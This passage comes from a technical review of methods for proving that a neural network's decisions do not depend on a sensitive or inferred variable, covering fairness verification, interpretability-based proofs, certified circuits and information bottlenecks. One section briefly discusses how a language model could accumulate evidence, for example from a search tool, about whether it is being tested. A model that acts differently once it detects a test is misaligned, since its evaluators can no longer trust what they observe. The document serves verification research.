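This is too slow for most networks. The hidden units compute $\max(0,a)$, so each is either on or off, and an exact backward analysis has to consider every combination. Four units have 16 combinations, and $n$ units have $2^n$. Urban and colleagues therefore begin with a cheaper forward analysis:

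1. Divide the input space into boxes, splitting only along the other inputs, so that every box contains all ages.
2. For each box, calculate the range of values each unit can take. Many units will be on, or off, throughout the box.
3. If every input in the box must get the same answer, certify the box.
4. If only a few units could be either on or off, pass the box to the backward analysis.
5. Otherwise, halve the box and try again. Set it aside as undecided once it reaches a minimum size.

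The tests used networks that predict income from census data, and each run was limited to 13 hours. The table gives the best result for each network size.

| Hidden units | Share of the whole input space analysed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% |
| 80 | 61.4% |
| 320 | 24.3% |
| 1,280 | No result |

The analysed share of the input space can include regions where the sensitive input affects the network's output. Questions about smaller regions are easier to answer. For the network with 1,280 units, the method covered 83% of the region for white people aged 53 or younger in about seven hours. It covered 99.9% of a region that made up 0.009% of the input space in about seven minutes.

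Urban and colleagues also trained networks on credit data that they had altered so that age made no difference to the outcome. For requests above 1,000 euros, the networks' answers still changed with age in a median of about 6.7% of the input space. The networks had learned a dependence that nothing in their data rewarded, which Urban and colleagues attribute to the training process.

### How far verification reaches

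*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) analyses two copies of a network together, one for each value of the protected input, and splits the input space where their answers might differ. Across 32 networks, it certified between 19% and 99.8% of the input space. The analysis took less than two minutes for the largest network, which had 10,000 hidden units but only six inputs, making the space much easier to divide.

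All 32 networks also had a counterexample to the property, so no amount of computing power could have produced a complete certificate for any of them. Designers who want such a certificate will probably have to build or train the network with the property in mind.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verification is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, although practical tools have improved quickly. *NNV3* (2026) describes a tool that checks one person's record at a time. When only the sensitive attribute could vary, the tool certified 87% to 89% of census records, in under a second each.

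Claims about all inputs are harder because they compare two runs of the network. Suppose a score equals $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and two runs have the same $x$ but different values of $s$. A tool that calculates the score's range separately for each run can show only that the scores differ by at most 1. A tool that tracks the difference directly can show that it is 0. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to prove a related property, that small changes to an input never switch the network from one confident answer to another. The method worked on networks with 500 units in a layer or six layers of 50, whereas the previous best method reached 15 units.

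Transformers are even harder to verify because attention multiplies activations together. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as underexplored. The paper's guarantees cover small changes to the lists of numbers that represent words, and such changes may mean little for real text. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query a language model must, in the worst case, try every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of length ten. A verifier that reads the weights could do better, but the MLP blocks of QwQ-32B alone have about 1.8 million neurons, 180 times as many as the largest network that Kim and colleagues analysed.

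### A variable that is not an input

Even unlimited computing power would not settle what to verify. The formula above requires an $s$ that can change while $x$ stays the same. An applicant's recorded age meets this requirement, but political views that a recommender infers from a user's history do not, because two histories that suggest different views will also differ in topics, newspapers and reading times. Similarly, to turn a test of a language model into a real conversation, researchers might have to change names, dates and how plausible the story is, and some of those details may properly affect the answer.

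There is no agreed formal statement of "the same input with a different value" for such variables. Researchers could supply one in at least three ways:

- They could list pairs of inputs that they regard as alike except for the variable, and require the same decision for both members of each pair. The proof would say nothing about pairs they left out.
- They could use a simulator $g$ that generates an input from the variable $z$ and everything else, $u$, and require $f(g(u,z_1))=f(g(u,z_2))$ for all $u$, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The proof would be only as relevant as the simulator is realistic.
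- They could identify $z$ with a direction $w$ in the activations $h$ of some layer and require $F(h+aw)=F(h)$, where $F$ is the function the later layers compute, for every $h$ and $a$ that could occur. The proof would cover only that representation of $z$, and the network might use another copy.

### Proofs built from an explanation of the network

Researchers who understand how a network works may be able to prove things about it with less calculation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tried this with 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. The networks had to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and were right 99.92% of the time on average.

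The researchers worked out that the attention head focuses on the largest number and copies it to the output. They then wrote programs that calculate a minimum accuracy from a network's weights, assuming the worst about anything this explanation leaves out. They proved that each program gives a valid minimum for any weights, so an inaccurate explanation makes the guarantee weaker but not false.

| What the proof checks | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
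|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers, with a tighter way of bounding sums | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Combinations of two numbers, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proofs that need less computation also scale better, but they guarantee less. Doubling the range of possible numbers multiplies the computation needed to check every input by about 32, compared with 8 for combinations of three and about 4 for combinations of two.

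The main obstacle for larger networks is computation that nobody can explain. Each unexplained part may have a small effect, but unless researchers know how these effects combine, they have to assume the worst combination in their proof. For example, if each of 40 steps could enlarge an error by 10%, they would have to allow for an error about 45 times as large. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the guarantee became worthless even though the real error was small.

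These proofs guarantee a minimum average accuracy, but they don't show that a pathway is absent. The general method works for any formally defined score, so in principle the score could be how often the decision stays the same when $z$ changes. But a guarantee of 95.3% would still allow the decision to change on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Only a guarantee of 100% would rule out dependence. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites later work on such proofs by Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025), and notes that useful bounds generally require an explanation of the network's causal mechanism.

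### What "certified" and "provable" circuits guarantee

The certificates of Anani and colleagues cover whether a discovery method selects the same components after small changes to the dataset, so they do not show that an excluded component has no effect. A method that ignored the data and always excluded the component carrying the forecast would get a perfect certificate, because its selection would never change.

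Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something about the network's output. Let $C$ be a circuit and $\alpha$ the values of all the components outside it. One of their guarantees is that

$$\|f_C(x\mid\alpha)-f(x)\|\le\delta$$

for every input $x$ in a region, such as small neighbourhoods around sample images, with $\alpha$ fixed. The circuit then matches the network in that region to within $\delta$. Another guarantee keeps $x$ fixed at each sample input and lets $\alpha$ take any values that inputs in the region could produce.

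The guarantee with varying $\alpha$ comes closest to a proof that the forecast is unused. If every component that carries the forecast is outside the circuit, no forecast that arises in the region can move the output on a sample input by more than $\delta$. But researchers would have to show that the circuit contains no copy of the forecast and cannot compute one. The region would also have to include the forecasts they care about, and a small neighbourhood around one item may not include them. Hadad and colleagues tested their method on vision models.

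Even a provably faithful circuit with no unnecessary components can misrepresent which inputs the output depends on. In one toy example, the output equals $x_2$ whatever the value of $x_1$. One faithful circuit is a single component that copies $x_2$. Another has two components, one that copies $x_1$ and one that computes whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and both are needed to recover $x_2$. The second circuit uses $x_1$ twice, although $x_1$ never affects the output.

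Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved a form of non-dependence for a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The circuit decides whether to close a quotation with a single or double mark. On 1,280 chosen prompts, it gave the same answer whenever two prompts differed only in ways Somani had declared irrelevant. To make the proof possible, Somani removed the model's normalisation steps and replaced attention heads with short programs, so the result applies to a rebuilt model. A solver also found a counterexample outside the chosen prompts.

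The list of prompts is finite, so running the circuit on all of them would have given nearly the same assurance about its answers. The proof also guarantees that each answer stays the same if the numbers in the final residual stream each change by up to 0.01.

### Keeping the information out

Designers can also try to keep the protected variable from affecting the decision, most simply by withholding it from the network. If a network never receives a person's race, changing only the recorded race cannot change its output. This is true of a network of any size, and the proof takes one line.

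The network can still use other inputs as proxies for race. Urban and colleagues give the example of a lender's network that uses ZIP codes. They can treat the ZIP code as the sensitive input and check whether it affects the network's output, but they have to know about the proxy first. A recommender's designers can't withhold users' political views without withholding most of the users' history.

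Alternatively, designers can remove the information at an internal layer $T$ that all later computation must pass through. The argument for such a bottleneck uses mutual information, $I(Z;T)$, which measures in bits how much $T$ reveals about $Z$. If the decision $D$ depends on the input only through $T$, the data-processing inequality states that

$$I(Z;D)\le I(Z;T).$$

If $T$ contains no information about the forecast, the decision doesn't either, whatever the later layers compute. This result covers every possible encoding of the forecast, which a failed probe does not.

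But a decision can depend on a variable without containing information about it. Take the earlier rule $D=s\cdot z$, and suppose that $T$ holds only this product and that $s$ and $z$ are independent and each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The product alone reveals nothing about $z$, so $I(Z;T)=0$, but changing $z$ always changes the decision. To rule this out, $T$ must contain no information about $z$ even for someone who knows everything else about the input, $u$:

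$$I(Z;T\mid U)=0.$$

For an inferred variable, this again raises the question of what counts as "everything else". The condition also applies to one distribution of inputs, so it does not cover inputs that never occur in it.

Proxies are a problem here too. Suppose 80% of one newspaper's articles shift views to the right, compared with 20% of another's, and the two publish equally often. If $T$ still identifies the newspaper, it contains about 0.28 bits of information about the forecast, and a later layer can predict the forecast with 80% accuracy. Removing the newspaper's identity from $T$ as well would discard information about what users like to read.

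Information can also return after the bottleneck. In a transformer, later layers read from every position in the text, so designers have to remove the variable at every position and from anything that arrives later. For example, a recommender gets new evidence about a user's views from the next day's clicks, and a language model's search tool may return a page about the test the model is taking. If each of 100 steps leaked only 0.01 bits about whether the model is in a test, the total would be one bit, enough to settle the question.

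Finally, designers have to show that the layer contains no information about the variable. Erasure with LEACE guarantees only that linear probes can't recover the variable, so a forecast stored as the product of two activations could pass through. Narrowing the layer doesn't help much either, because a forecast with two possible values needs only one bit.

### Training a network to fit a causal model

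Instead of searching a finished network for a causal model, designers can train the network to fit one. In interchange intervention training, a method from Geiger and others, they choose a part $S$ of the activations to hold a variable. During training, they swap in the value of $S$ from another input and penalise the network when its output differs from the causal model's. With $\ell$ as the penalty for a mismatch, the network minimises

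$$\sum_{b,s}\ell\big(D_{\mathcal L}(b,\,S\leftarrow s),\;D_{\mathcal H}(b,s)\big)$$

over base inputs $b$ and source inputs $s$, usually along with its ordinary training objective.

If the causal model has no arrow from the forecast to the decision, the network can fit the model perfectly by ignoring $S$ and using a copy of the forecast stored elsewhere. Designers could require $S$ to determine a separate output that reports the forecast, which would ensure that $S$ carries the forecast but wouldn't rule out another copy. As with any training, a good fit on the swaps used in training does not prove a good fit on all others.

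An experiment by Somani shows that a network can easily avoid a structure imposed on it. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, Somani replaced attention heads with fixed programs and retrained the model to restore its performance. The model regained its performance but bypassed the programs. When Somani changed the training to make the replaced heads necessary, the computation moved to a later head. Only a third training objective, which suppressed these alternative routes, produced circuits that passed verification.

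Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, start with a network that a verifier has shown to ignore a sensitive input, then randomise that input during training so that the network never learns to use it. They call the result a formal guarantee, but their main theorem is that the network is "expected to be" fair after an update, and the argument relies on averages and on approximations for small updates. It therefore doesn't prove that the network is fair for every input.

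### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What it can prove | Networks | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying an input | The decision never changes with that input in the certified region | Up to 10,000 hidden units, with few inputs | The variable is a separate input |
| Proof from an explanation | A minimum average score | One-layer transformers with one head | The score measures the dependence |
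| Provably faithful circuit | The circuit matches the network to within $\delta$ near chosen inputs | Vision models | The circuit has no copy of the variable |
| Stability certificate | A few changes to the dataset don't change which components the method selects | Vision models and GPT-2 small | The method selects the components that matter |
| Withholding an input | The decision never changes with that input alone | Any size | No other input is a proxy |
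| Bottleneck | The decision contains no information about the variable | Any size | The layer contains none, and nothing bypasses it |
| Interchange intervention training | Nothing without a separate proof | Any network designers can train this way | $S$ contains the only copy of the variable |

Designers could combine some of these methods. A large network could reduce each pair of user and item to a few named quantities, such as how well the topic matches the user's interests and how recent the item is, and a small network could turn those quantities into a score. If the forecast were one of the quantities, a verifier could try to prove that it never affects the ranking, or designers could leave it out. They would still have to check whether the other quantities contain information about the forecast. The recommendations might also be less accurate.
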